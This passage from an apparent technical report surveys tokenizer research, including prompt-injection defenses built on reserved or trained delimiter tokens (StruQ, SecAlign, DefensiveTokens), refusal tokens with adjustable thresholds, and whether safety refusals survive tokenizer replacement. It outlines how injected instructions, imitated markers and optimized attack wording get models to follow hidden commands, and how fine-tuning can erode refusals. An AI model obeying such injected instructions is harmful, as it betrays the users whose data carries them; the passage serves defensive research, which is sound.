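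However, OpenAI used this extended vocabulary in every stage of training, so gpt-oss never had to learn new tokens partway through. Harmony shows that an old vocabulary can support a new chat format, but it isn't evidence that a trained model can easily learn new markers.

### The empty places in Llama 3

Meta left room in Llama 3's vocabulary for special tokens that might be needed later. The vocabulary has 128,256 entries, of which 128,000 are ordinary tokens and 256 are special ones. In the first release, only five of the special tokens had a function. Two marked the beginning and end of a text, two enclosed the name of a role, and one ended a turn. The other 251 were numbered placeholders.

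Land and Bartolo write that developers generally include such tokens so that others can fine-tune the model without changing its tokenizer. Adding a token beyond the end of the vocabulary lengthens both matrices and requires changes to any software that expects 128,256 rows. A reserved token avoids both changes because it already has a number and a row in each matrix.

Meta soon used some of the reserved tokens itself, adding markers for tool use to Llama without enlarging the vocabulary. In Llama 3.1, one placeholder became a marker for Python code, and another became a marker for a message that ends before the model's turn is over, for instance because the model is waiting for a tool. PyTorch's code for tokenizers of this kind lists both as special tokens.

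### Separating instructions from data

The best-studied safeguard built on such markers defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model should only process, such as an email. Sizhe Chen of UC Berkeley has led a series of studies on this defense. The first, *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), replaced every part of Alpaca's text markers with a reserved token: one for the hash marks, one for the colon, and one each for "instruction", "input" and "response".

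StruQ has two parts. The first is a program that puts the trusted instruction and the untrusted data into separate sections and deletes anything in the data that spells a marker. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, since removing one marker can join the text on either side into another. The second is training on examples, half of them normal and half with an extra instruction in the data where the task allows it, sometimes after a fake answer and fake markers. The correct response always answers the real instruction and ignores the extra one.

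The researchers tested Llama-7B and Mistral-7B on 208 tasks. StruQ reduced the highest success rate of any handwritten injection from 96 percent to no more than 2 percent. Attacks in which a program searches for the best wording were much harder to stop, and the strongest still succeeded in 58 percent of cases on Llama and 56 percent on Mistral.

The reserved tokens contributed less to this than the design suggests. When Chen and colleagues kept Alpaca's text markers but used the same training and a strict filter, the best attack with real or imitated markers succeeded in 1 percent of cases, the same rate as with reserved tokens. Answers were slightly better with reserved tokens. A judge preferred them to a reference model's answers 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 66.0 percent for text markers. The filter and the training seem to provide most of the protection. Even the final version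 of the filter deletes every pair of hash marks, which many ordinary documents use for headings.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, changed the training. StruQ only makes the good answer more likely, but a model can produce so many different texts that this does little to rule out the bad one. SecAlign trains on pairs, a good answer to the real instruction and a bad answer to the injected one, with the loss

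L = −log σ(β(Δ_good − Δ_bad))

Here Δ is how much training has raised the log-probability of each answer, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. At the start of training, both values of Δ are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the good answer by 5 and lowers that of the bad one by 15, the loss falls to 0.13. The table shows how often the strongest attack succeeded on two chat models.

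| Defense | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 97% |
| StruQ | 27% | 45% |
| SecAlign | 1% | 8% |

For these two models, SecAlign needed no new tokens. In Llama 3, for example, the trusted instruction went into the system message and the untrusted data into the user message. This works for a program that summarizes documents, but it leaves no place for instructions from a user that the model should follow. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) therefore added a separate "input" role for untrusted data. Because a role in Llama 3 is an ordinary word between two markers, this needs no new token either.

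They also found that SecAlign does more damage than the first tests had shown. SecAlign always placed the injected instruction at the end of the data, so a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained this way learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's own request. It completed 15.5 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test of tool use, compared with 59.8 percent for the original model. Placing about half of the injections at the beginning of the data raised this to 84.5 percent. The improvement over the original model is odd, because these tasks contained no attacks. Fine-tuning may have helped in some unrelated way, perhaps with the form of the tool calls.

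The training answers also mattered. With answers from an old OpenAI model, the score on AgentDojo fell back to 15.5 percent, so Chen and colleagues used answers that the model itself had written before the training. Injections then succeeded in 1.9 percent of AgentDojo cases instead of 14.7 percent, and in 4.0 percent instead of 99.7 percent of cases in SEP, a test of following instructions. The study covers five models, including Qwen3.6-27B. Its main lesson for the tokenizer is that markers only provide a signal that a model can be trained to use, since a model with the same markers either ignored its user or worked well depending on its training.

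### Tokens that announce a refusal

The markers described so far appear in the model's input. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) adds tokens that the model writes itself, so that developers can adjust how often a finished model refuses. In the training data, every refusal begins with a "refuse" token and every other answer with a "respond" token, so the model learns to begin with one of them. For each question, the software checks the probability that the model assigns to the "refuse" token and inserts that token if the probability exceeds a threshold T. If the probability is 0.3, the model refuses at T = 0.1 and normally answers at T = 0.5, without further training.

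The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on ordinary conversations, about 10,000 refusals and about 1,000 harmless questions that resemble ones the model should refuse. The refusals covered dangerous requests and questions that were incomplete or had no definite answer. The test had 1,000 questions to refuse and 379 to answer. Even without a threshold, adding the two tokens raised the model's F1 score from 0.918 to 0.940. F1 combines the share the model refuses of the questions it should refuse with the share of its refusals that are correct.

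The researchers also tried a separate token for each of five kinds of refusal. Refusal rates were low for two kinds, requests that treat the model as a person ("humanizing") and "indeterminate" questions. Lowering the threshold for these two raised their refusal rates and had little effect on harmless questions. A single refusal token with the same threshold led to many more wrong refusals.

| Setting | F1 | Humanizing requests refused | Indeterminate questions refused | Harmless questions refused |
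|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five refusal tokens, no threshold | 0.935 | 85.2% | 85.6% | 11.6% |
| Five refusal tokens, T = 0.1 for two of them | 0.946 | 90.1% | 93.6% | 11.9% |
| One refusal token, T = 0.1 | 0.938 | 93.8% | 88.5% | 22.8% |

The answer does not always match the token before it. In one run without a threshold, the model generated "respond" 323 times but refused in 46 of those cases. It generated "refuse" 1,048 times but answered in 29 of those cases, often by disclaiming any opinion and then describing what most experts think.

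The threshold also controls only refusals that training has tied to the token. In a second experiment on questions about recent events, raising the threshold reduced wrong refusals, but the model still refused at least about 35 percent of the answerable questions. Jain and colleagues attribute this to refusals the model had learned from the ordinary conversations. The method also depends on the software preventing users from entering the "respond" token, so, like StruQ, it needs a marker that nobody can type.

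### Control tokens in training text

A reserved token starts without any learned meaning only if the model has never seen it. Training data may include code or tutorials that mention the token's name, which can train it by accident. Land and Bartolo often found signs of this, for example in a token for masking words, which this type of model doesn't need.

Some special tokens match text that is common on the web, such as the HTML tags in Gemma's and Yi's vocabularies. Land and Bartolo at first found these tokens unreachable because the tokenizers split the tags into pieces. Google's Gemma team released a fix after Land and Bartolo reported the problem, while 01.AI advised users to avoid the "fast" version of Yi's tokenizer. Whether a tag became a special token could therefore depend on the installed software version.

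If a reserved token leaks into the training data, the model learns a meaning for it from the tutorials where it appears. A developer who later turns that token into a safety marker has to replace this meaning, and the model might write the marker when a user asks about chat formats. Before assigning a token, developers can check for leakage by comparing its embedding with those of tokens that certainly never occurred in the data. The same comparison reveals under-trained tokens.

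Developers can prevent new leaks of special tokens into the training data by splitting the tokens' names into ordinary tokens. But the model is still trained on tutorials that mention these names, and it may learn from them what the special tokens mean. When a user types such a name, the model receives only ordinary tokens, but it may still respond to them as if they were the special token.

Deleting the exact names of special tokens from users' input also misses slightly altered versions. In the StruQ experiments, models without the defense followed injected instructions behind such altered markers in 61 to 93 percent of cases, and a filter for the exact markers would have let all of these through. After StruQ's training, the rate was at most 1 percent. Stripping markers is still worth doing, but the model also has to learn that only the real ones count. Meta-SecAlign still lists imitated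 markers among the threats to test.

### How much a new token can learn

StruQ initialized each new token with the embedding of a matching word, so the token for "instruction" started with that word's embedding. Chen and colleagues report that fine-tuning could not teach the model a useful embedding from scratch. They suspect that random starting embeddings also hurt BIPIA, an earlier defense with its own delimiters that lowered a model's win rate from 53.9 to 26.0 percent.

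A year later, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, where new tokens worked best when their embeddings started from random values. They put five new tokens in front of the input and trained only those tokens' embeddings, about 20,000 numbers. With a single token on Llama 3.1 8B, handwritten injections succeeded in 0.48 percent of cases after a random start and 7.7 percent after a start from the embedding of a space.

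The learning rate probably explains much of the difference. StruQ changed the whole model and had to use a rate of 0.00002 for Llama. DefensiveTokens used 0.1, which is 5,000 times as high. At 0.01, a single token gave no protection. The absolute values of the entries in a finished embedding also add up to 4,332 on average, compared with 34 for an ordinary token, so no typed text is likely to have the same effect.

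Training the new tokens took an hour on four A100 graphics processors. In the largest test, with 31,000 cases, handwritten injections succeeded 0.24 percent of the time on average across four models, about the same rate as after retraining the weights. The success rate of attacks with optimized wording fell only from 95.2 to 48.8 percent. SecAlign was far better against these attacks on the two Llama models, with success rates of 1.9 and 1.0 percent, compared with 37.5 and 24.6 percent for the new tokens. It had no clear advantage on Falcon3 and Qwen2.5.

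There is also a limit to what a few embeddings can learn. When Chen and colleagues trained 20 of them with SecAlign's harder objective, no handwritten injection succeeded, but the win rate fell from 29.1 to 19.6 percent. Placing five tokens at the end of the input instead of the beginning also reduced the win rate, to 5.1 percent.

The main advantage of this defense is that developers can undo it by leaving the tokens out, and the model then behaves exactly as before. Others have begun to use the method. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) trains 20 such tokens to protect a model against injections, again without changing its weights.

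None of these safeguards strictly required a token reserved in advance, since StruQ and DefensiveTokens both added new tokens to existing models. A reserved token saves the developer from enlarging the matrices and adapting the software, which is considerable work for a model that thousands of people have built on. But the developer still needs access to the weights and suitable training examples.

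The work also depends on whether the model only has to read the token or must generate it as well. A defensive token needs only an input embedding. A refusal token also needs an output row, and if its place already existed during pretraining, every training step adjusted that row to make the token less likely to be generated. Developers can correct for this by replacing the row with a copy of a suitable word's row before fine-tuning. None of this requires changing the ordinary vocabulary, so filling a reserved place does not repair any defects there.

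## Replacing the tokenizer of a trained model

Developers can remove defects from the ordinary vocabulary only by changing it. The most thorough way is to give the trained model a different tokenizer, which researchers call tokenizer transfer. Most use it to make a model faster in a language its old vocabulary covers badly, and they design their tests for that purpose.

### What breaks

A new tokenizer assigns different numbers to tokens, but the model still uses each number to look up a row in the old embedding matrix. Without further work, most of these rows would belong to unrelated tokens. If a token occurs in both vocabularies, the developer can copy its row to the new position. The remaining tokens have no row to copy in either the input or the output matrix.

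The later layers also depend on the old tokens. *BuzzASR* (2026), which adapts OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper to individual languages, gives the example of the German word "Geschwindigkeit" (speed). Whisper's tokenizer splits it into "G", "esch", "wind" and "igkeit", and a model with such a vocabulary has to combine the four pieces into the word in its early layers. If a German tokenizer keeps the word as one token, the token's new embedding row must supply the representation that several layers used to build.

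Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl (2025), in *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer*, see the main risk in the attention layers, where the model updates its representation of each token using information from the tokens before it. Replacing the tokenizer changes those earlier tokens, and therefore the information available, even for words whose own embedding rows are correct.

### Averaging the old pieces

The cheapest remedy is to split each new token with the old tokenizer and average the rows of the pieces. Suppose rows had only two numbers:

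| Piece | Row |
|---|---|
| G | (1, 0) |
| esch | (0, 1) |
| wind | (3, 1) |
| igkeit | (0, 2) |
| Average, the new row for "Geschwindigkeit" | (1, 1) |

If the first number reflected weather, the new token for "speed" would get most of its value of 1 from "wind", which has nothing to do with the meaning of "speed". Reordering the pieces would also leave the average unchanged.

*Token Distillation* (2025) makes a similar point about "palatable", which one tokenizer splits into "pal", "at" and "able". The model can work out the word's meaning in its layers, so none of the pieces has to contain it. Averaging is therefore mainly a starting point for further training. It does well in that role, and *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* cites two comparisons in which it was competitive with more elaborate methods.

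### Sparse combinations of shared tokens

If another model already uses the new tokenizer, its embeddings contain information about the missing tokens. Goddard and Fernandes Neto (2025), in *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, call this model the donor. Their method describes each new token as a mixture of a few tokens that both models have:

1. Take the new token's row in the donor and find the shared token whose row has the largest inner product with it, positive or negative.
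2. Calculate how much of that shared row best approximates the new token's row, and subtract it.
3. Find the shared token that best matches the remainder, recalculate all the amounts together, and repeat until there are k shared tokens.
4. Mix the same shared tokens in the same amounts, but use their rows from the model that receives the tokenizer.

Suppose the donor's row for the new token is (2, 1) and its rows for two shared tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the amounts are 2 and 1. If the receiving model's rows for the shared tokens are (0, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 1), the new row is 2 · (0, 1, 1) + 1 · (2, 0, 1) = (2, 2, 3). The two models can have rows of different lengths because only the amounts carry over. In a real case with k = 8, the Chinese token for "expert" became 0.166 of " experts", 0.163 of " expert" and smaller amounts of six others, including the Chinese for "teacher" and "assets".

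The method assumes that both models arrange their shared tokens in roughly the same pattern, up to a rotation. Goddard and Fernandes Neto don't prove this, but they cite earlier work that supports it. The method needs no training, and it processed about 41,000 tokens in 38 seconds on one H100 graphics processor with k = 8. The results below are for k = 64. Fewer bits per byte mean better predictions.

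| New tokenizer → model | MMLU (knowledge) | GSM8K (math) | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 → Mistral NeMo 12B | 64.5 → 62.2% | 55.9 → 14.6% | 0.530 → 0.742 |
| Qwen 2.5 → Llama 3 1B | 36.7 → 36.4% | 6.8 → 1.4% | 0.661 → 0.716 |
| Mistral NeMo → Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.0 → 70.6% | 82.6 → 78.0% | 0.585 → 0.678 |

The small MMLU loss in the second row is weak evidence for the method, because the model hardly used its new embedding rows. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 share about 110,000 tokens, including almost all the English ones in such tests, and filling the new embedding rows with zeros gave the same MMLU score. The first row is a harder test because the tokenizers share only about 71,000 tokens. In that test, filling with zeros gave 58.5 percent, and FOCUS, an older method that averages shared tokens' embeddings by similarity, gave 23.0 percent, which is no better than guessing.

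The large losses in math come from how the tokenizers split numbers. Llama 3 groups digits in threes and has 1,110 number tokens, while Mistral NeMo and Qwen process one digit at a time. When the two tokenizers treated numbers alike, as in the last row of the table, the GSM8K score fell by only 5.6 percent, compared with 74 and 79 percent in the other two rows. Goddard and Fernandes Neto suspect that mixing other tokens distorts the embedding rows for numbers.

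That explanation fits Mistral NeMo, which needed rows for a thousand three-digit numbers, but not the Llama model, which already had a row for each digit. Filling the new rows with zeros also gave the same GSM8K score of 1.4 percent. The loss must therefore come mostly from the later layers, which had learned to calculate with groups of three digits, so no method that only fills in missing rows can repair it.

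Copying shared rows can also carry over defects that the replacement was meant to remove. A transfer between Llama 3 and Qwen, for example, would probably copy the under-trained row of " ForCanBeConverted", which both vocabularies inherited from cl100k.

Developers already use the method. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) gave three small Qwen3 models a Portuguese tokenizer and cut their vocabulary from 151,000 to 49,000 tokens. The models kept much of their performance on harder benchmarks but got worse at easier tasks that depend more on predicting text.

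### Learning the new rows from the model

The original model can also provide training targets for the model with the new tokenizer. *Token Distillation* adjusts a new token's embedding until the model's internal states match those that the old tokens would have produced. Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer (MATT), by Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl, instead compares what each stretch of text contributes to later tokens in the two models.

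MATT first cuts a text at points where neither tokenizer has a token running across the cut. In an attention layer, token i gathers a vector vⱼ from each earlier token j, with a weight Aᵢⱼ. The contribution of a whole segment S is

s(i, S) = Σ Aᵢⱼ · vⱼ

where the sum runs over the tokens in S. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a word into two pieces with weights 0.2 and 0.3 and vectors (1, 0) and (0, 2). Together they contribute (0.2, 0.6). If the new tokenizer has one token for the word, training adjusts its row until that token alone contributes about (0.2, 0.6). The rest of the model stays fixed.

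In the main experiment, Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl added more than 80,000 tokens to the tokenizer of Gemma 3 12B to improve its handling of Ukrainian. They trained the new rows on about 240 million tokens of text and compared contributions only at layer 12 of 34, which saves time. The table shows average scores on two Ukrainian multiple-choice tests and four Ukrainian translation and summarization tests. WECHSEL uses a bilingual dictionary to find related tokens, and Transtokenizers uses translated sentences.

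| Method | Training time | Multiple choice | Translation and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tokenizer | – | 78.18 | 12.68 |
| WECHSEL | none | 23.64 | 0.00 |
| Transtokenizers | none | 53.96 | 0.06 |
| FOCUS | none | 42.96 | 2.07 |
| FOCUS, then next-token training of the new rows | 7 hours | 73.78 | 8.72 |
| Token Distillation | 8 hours 20 minutes | 71.06 | 6.68 |
| MATT | 7 hours | 77.27 | 11.81 |

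A model that can choose the right answer may still be unable to write. Transtokenizers kept more than two thirds of the multiple-choice score but almost none of the ability to translate. Even MATT's good average hides a large loss. On one test, translation from English into Ukrainian fell from 14.36 to 8.70 points, while translation in the other direction rose from 26.32 to 27.89. (A second test of translation into Ukrainian rose slightly, from 3.52 to 4.71.)

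MATT did less well on smaller models. Across Arabic, German, Japanese and Swahili, Gemma 3 4B's score fell from 58.26 to 55.23 on multiple choice, but by 43% on translation and summaries, from 10.76 to 6.14. Qwen 3 4B's scores on the same tasks fell from 61.09 to 54.00 and from 13.41 to 8.93. All these transfers added tokens without removing any old ones.

Other methods train the whole model to reproduce its old predictions through an entirely new tokenizer. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) compares the probabilities that the old and new models assign to stretches of text that start and end at token boundaries in both tokenizations. If the old model assigns the single token "revolution" a probability of 0.6, and the new one assigns its three pieces probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the method compares 0.6 with 0.8 · 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.648 and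 trains the new model to reduce the difference. The method moved chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B to Qwen 2's tokenizer while largely retaining their performance.

*Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) made the same change to Llama 3.2 3B, starting with new embedding and output layers, and came close to the original model on three of seven benchmarks. *TokAlign++* (2026) reports that Pythia models kept 98.31 percent of their performance with Gemma's tokenizer, although the two vocabularies overlap by only 6.23 percent. The models kept 99.43 percent with Llama 3's tokenizer but 96.2 percent with Llama 2's, perhaps because Llama 2's vocabulary is smaller, so the models lost many embedding parameters.

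### Continued pretraining

The most expensive approach is to resume pretraining with the new tokenizer, so that the later layers can adapt as well. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Polish Language Modeling through Tokenizer Optimization*, did this for Bielik, a family of Polish models. They replaced a vocabulary of 32,128 tokens with a Polish one of 32,000 and used FOCUS to fill in the new rows. Training then had two stages:

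- 4 billion tokens, which changed only the embedding and output matrices and the two lowest and two highest layers
- 16 billion tokens, which changed the whole model

Freezing the middle layers at first protects the model's existing knowledge while the outer layers learn to map the new tokens to and from the old internal states. Ociepa and colleagues found this stage critical for stable training. They then repeated all post-training, using about 20 million example conversations, 114,000 preference examples and 143,000 reinforcement learning tasks.

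On a group of Polish benchmarks, the 11-billion-parameter model scored 64.11 with the new tokenizer, down from 65.93 with the old one. The 7-billion version scored 61.66, down from 62.46. The new tokenizer shortened the preamble of the Polish constitution from 747 to 375 tokens, but it lengthened the English translation from 408 to 631, so the model is less efficient for English users.

Ociepa and colleagues chose FOCUS because it had beaten MATT and several other methods in earlier tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter Bielik. Those tests measured the training loss after 4 billion tokens of continued pretraining, which may explain why they seem to contradict the Ukrainian results. MATT's advantage may disappear when the rest of the model trains for that long.

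Goddard and Fernandes Neto also trained their Llama 3 1B model on 2 billion tokens after the transfer. Its bits per byte improved from 0.716 to 0.673, close to the original model's 0.661. Its score on a multilingual test of understanding stayed about 17 percent below the original's, perhaps because the training text was all English.

### Extending and pruning

Developers can keep more of the old tokenizer by pruning tokens they don't need and adding ones they do. They usually extend a vocabulary by building a second tokenizer on new text and appending the missing tokens. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* shows why this wastes space. If the old rules build "information" from "inform" and "ation", adding "infor" and "mation" achieves nothing, because the old merges run first.

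The paper instead continues BPE from where the original tokenizer stopped, counting pairs in text that the old rules have already merged. In tests on 70 languages, the usual method left between 3.6 and 10.5 percent of the added tokens unreachable through merges, while the new method left none and encoded text up to 9.6 percent more efficiently on average. After continued pretraining, models extended with the usual method showed signs of under-trained tokens. Extending a tokenizer this way can therefore add the defect that a developer wants to remove.

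In the pruning experiment, the researchers removed 80,000 of the 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary without a noticeable loss in Estonian or English. As pruning increased, translation quality declined before multiple-choice scores did. The result applies only to those two languages, since most of the deleted tokens presumably served others.

The researchers then replaced 16,000 tokens in two smaller Llama models and continued pretraining on Estonian and English text. The new vocabulary reduced training time by 26 percent. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 48.7 percent on Estonian reading comprehension, compared with 52.9 percent after the same training with the original tokenizer. Its English score fell from 74.2 to 65.0 percent with the new vocabulary and to 64.7 percent with the original tokenizer, so the continued training caused the drop, not the new vocabulary.

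### Whether refusals survive

All these tests measure capability. No published experiment appears to compare how often a model refuses harmful requests before and after a transfer. Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl used Gemma base models, which had no safety training and therefore no trained refusals to lose. The distillation studies report tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, but none of safety.

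Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, come closest to a direct measurement. They added 10,000 tokens to finished chat models for each of seven languages, including Amharic, Bengali and Tamil, then trained the models on 500 million tokens of ordinary text. They also ran the same training with the old vocabulary, which separates the effect of the new tokens from that of the training.

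The table shows averages over the seven languages, or over three for Qwen3. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions in English. The other two tests are in the new language. TruthfulQA tests whether the model avoids common falsehoods, and ToxiGen tests whether it assigns higher probability to harmless sentences than to hateful ones. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Model | Test | Original | Trained, old vocabulary | Trained, new tokens |
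|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | IFEval | 70% | 37% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TruthfulQA | 36% | 53% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ToxiGen | 9% | 14% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 73% | 30% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 36% | 46% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ToxiGen | 9% | 14% | 20% |
| Qwen3 14B | IFEval | 65% | 61% | 55% |
| Qwen3 14B | TruthfulQA | 62% | 70% | 72% |
| Qwen3 14B | ToxiGen | 11% | 11% | 26% |

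The two smaller models lost about half of their ability to follow instructions, even with the old vocabulary, so the loss came from training a chat model on plain text and not from the new tokens. Qwen3 14B lost much less, but the new tokens do seem to have added to its loss.

The safety scores mostly rose, but they are hard to interpret. A model that understands Amharic better may score better on an Amharic toxicity test without being safer. TruthfulQA also looks unreliable here, since Llama's scores after training with the old vocabulary ranged from 0 percent in Amharic and Tamil to 94 percent in Sinhala. None of the tests includes requests the model should refuse.

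Yamaguchi and colleagues recovered part of the lost ability without more training by blending the adapted model's layers with those of the original and copying back the original rows of the chat markers. This raised the average IFEval score from 40 to 54 percent for Qwen2.5 and from 34 to 47 percent for Llama. Without the copying, Llama scored 39 percent. A transfer can therefore disturb the chat format even when the markers stay in the vocabulary.

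Refusals may well not carry over automatically when the tokenizer is replaced, because the safety training covered only text as the old tokenizer split it. Wolf and colleagues also cite evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, and the usual opening of a refusal may consist of different tokens after the transfer.

Methods such as MATT might avoid this problem, because they train the model to process the new tokens much as it processed the old ones. But they train on ordinary text, and similar training by Wolf and colleagues hardly improved refusals unless the data included harmful requests. Adding such requests to the transfer data would be an obvious experiment.

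Continued pretraining also risks weakening the model's safety training. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites studies in which later fine-tuning had this effect, sometimes with data that seemed harmless. The model may still recognize harmful requests afterwards but no longer refuse them.

A developer should therefore test refusals again after every transfer and be ready to repeat the safety training, as Ociepa and colleagues repeated their whole post-training. Someone who adapts a downloaded model usually lacks the original developer's data for this, and may be unable to restore what the transfer damaged.

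Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* that a donor's vocabulary can cause failures in the model that receives it. Goddard and Fernandes Neto themselves ask users to evaluate every transplanted model for safety before deploying it.

### Small models and the largest ones

For small open models, these results largely refute the claim that the tokenizer is irreversible. A team with a few graphics processors can extend a vocabulary in hours, and Bielik shows that a full replacement can lower scores on the main benchmarks by less than two points. The developer has to accept some loss, most likely in math or in writing the new language, and check safety separately.

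The evidence for the largest models is indirect, since none of these studies used models close to that size. Larger models may tolerate the change better. Gemma 3 lost less at 12 billion parameters than at 4 billion, and Qwen3 14B followed instructions better after training than the smaller models did, although the languages differed in both comparisons.

A large laboratory could probably afford the compute to replace a trained model's tokenizer. Liquid AI's extension added only about 3 percent to the model's earlier training, and the same share of a $500 million pretraining run would be about $14 million. But the laboratory would also have to repeat its post-training and safety tests, rebuild any filters that work on individual tokens, and explain to customers why their prompts now have different token counts. It could instead introduce the new tokenizer with its next model, as Anthropic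 did with Claude Opus 4.7, and do most of that work only once.

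## Proposals for curated vocabularies

A developer introducing a new tokenizer with the next model can also try to avoid the old one's defects. Researchers have proposed changing the text BPE is trained on, the rule that chooses each merge, and the checks on the finished vocabulary.

### Cleaning the tokenizer corpus

The most direct measure is to train the tokenizer on text drawn from the filtered training data. The comparison of GPT-NeoX and OLMo suggests that this would prevent many under-trained tokens.

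Developers often keep filtering data for months after they build the tokenizer, but the tokenizer corpus can be small enough to draw again. *MUTANT* (Rana, Menezes and colleagues, 2025) describes a tokenizer for English, program code and 22 Indian languages, built at the Indian company Krutrim. The tokenizer averaged 2.42 tokens per word when trained on 1 GB of text and 1.80 when trained on 10 GB, with no further improvement at 50 GB. Alqahtani and colleagues cite a study in which quality leveled off only at 150 to 180 GB, but even that is a small part of a large model's training data. A developer could therefore take a fresh sample after the last round of filtering and run BPE again shortly before training the model.

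Rana and colleagues also cleaned their web text before sampling from it. They removed duplicates, boilerplate and leftover HTML, and checked that each text was in the script of its supposed language. *SupraTok* (2025) offers an optional filter against repetitive documents. It calculates the entropy of each document's pairs of neighboring characters:

H = − Σ p(b) log₂ p(b)

where p(b) is the share of pair b among all the pairs. The filter keeps 10 percent of documents with an entropy below 3.0, half of those between 3.0 and 4.5, and 90 percent of the rest. A page that only repeats "xqz" contains just three pairs ("xq", "qz" and "zx"), so its entropy is about 1.6 and the filter would probably drop it.

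This filter would do little against the spam in o200k. The hijacked page that named a lottery game 67 times was mostly ordinary news, which keeps the entropy high. Chinese also has thousands of characters and therefore far more possible pairs than English, so cutoffs chosen for English would rarely catch a Chinese page.

### Counting sources as well as occurrences

Cleaning also misses legitimate text that is common in only one place. Program code contains a lot of it, because a large project repeats its own names thousands of times. In *From Where Words Come*, Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026) examined how such text affects the vocabularies of three code models. They took the 2 percent of each vocabulary whose embeddings were most similar to those of unused tokens and sorted these tokens by type.

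| Type of token | Qwen 2.5 Coder 3B | CodeGemma 7B | StarCoder2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Latin words or characters | 92.9% | 60.9% | 2.6% |
| Names of variables and functions, or parts of them | 0.1% | 1.2% | 44.0% |
| Latin words in capitals | 0.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Other Latin words | 2.2% | 9.5% | 24.7% |
| Punctuation | 4.1% | 10.2% | 12.2% |
| Special tokens, numbers and the rest | 0.7% | 17.0% | 7.8% |

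These are suspects, since the researchers did not test them with prompts, but they follow a clear pattern. Qwen and CodeGemma have large vocabularies that cover many human languages, and most of their suspects come from those languages. StarCoder2 has only about 49,000 tokens, and its suspects come mainly from code. For example, token 48,263 seems to be a variable name containing the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum" with a typo, "ipum". Because of the typo, hardly any other project will use the token. BPE also created a series of fragments to build it, and many of these are suspects too.

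To prevent this, Chizhov and colleagues record two more numbers for every pair: R, the number of code repositories that contain it, and L, the number of programming languages. They then change BPE in one of two ways. A skip rule rejects any merge with too small an R or L. A priority rule multiplies the pair's frequency F by these numbers, for instance

priority = F · log R · L

The skip rule can safely discard whole branches of merges, because a longer token can't occur in more repositories than its parts do.

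In the small corpus, "then" appears six times and the spam string "xqz" appears eight times. Suppose all eight copies of "xqz" are on one page and "then" is on six different pages. Ordinary BPE starts with "xqz". With the priority F · log R, "xqz" scores 8 · log 1 = 0 and "then" scores 6 · log 6, or about 10.8, so BPE builds "then" first.

Chizhov and colleagues think the method could work for ordinary text, with documents or books as the sources and without the factor L, but they tested it only on code. Its effect on spam would depend largely on how widely the spam had spread. If a lottery game's name appears 67 times on each of 1,000 pages, ordinary BPE ranks it above a phrase that appears once on each of 60,000 pages. Multiplying each count by log R, where R is the number of pages, reverses the order, with scores of about 463,000 for the name and 660,000 for the phrase. But if spammers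 repeated the name as often on 10,000 hijacked pages, its score would rise to about 6.2 million and it would again rank above the phrase. Counting websites instead of pages would make the rule stricter, though not against a campaign that hijacks thousands of sites.

To test the method, the researchers built vocabularies of 32,768 tokens from code in 18 programming languages. They trained a 100-million-parameter model with each vocabulary and prompted it to repeat the 646 most suspicious tokens, using Land and Bartolo's threshold for under-trained tokens. They also checked how many tokens occurred at least once in newer code from GitHub.

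| How BPE chooses merges | Under-trained, of 646 tested | Tokens used in new code | Bytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| F (ordinary BPE) | 640 | 29,240 | 3.623 |
| F, skipping pairs in fewer than 4 languages | 52 | 31,416 | 3.623 |
| F · L | 151 | 31,267 | 3.637 |
| F · log R | 72 | 31,066 | 3.643 |
| F · log R · L | 44 | 31,567 | 3.642 |

The true improvement within this experiment may be larger than the measured drop from 640 to 44. Nearly every token tested from ordinary BPE failed, so its vocabulary probably had more under-trained tokens outside the tested group. When the researchers deleted tokens, starting with the most suspect, the first 2,000 deletions did not affect how well ordinary BPE compressed new code, while the new vocabularies began to compress worse after as few as 100.

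However, a production tokenizer would probably gain less. The vocabularies came from only 36,052 files, about 140 MB if the files were of average size. One project can easily dominate the counts in a sample that small, but it would have less influence in a larger corpus.

The method's main drawback is its memory use, because the program must track the repositories and languages for every pair. Skip rules also lengthen the process. A Java tokenizer that required 20 repositories per merge took 51,093 steps instead of 32,508, and one that required 30 ran out of merges before the vocabulary was full. Requiring more languages per merge tends to worsen compression for widely used languages such as Java and C#, while slightly improving it for smaller ones such as Lua. The finished vocabulary works in any standard BPE software. The models were too small to test for programming ability, and the study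 did not test refusals.

### Removing residue during the merging

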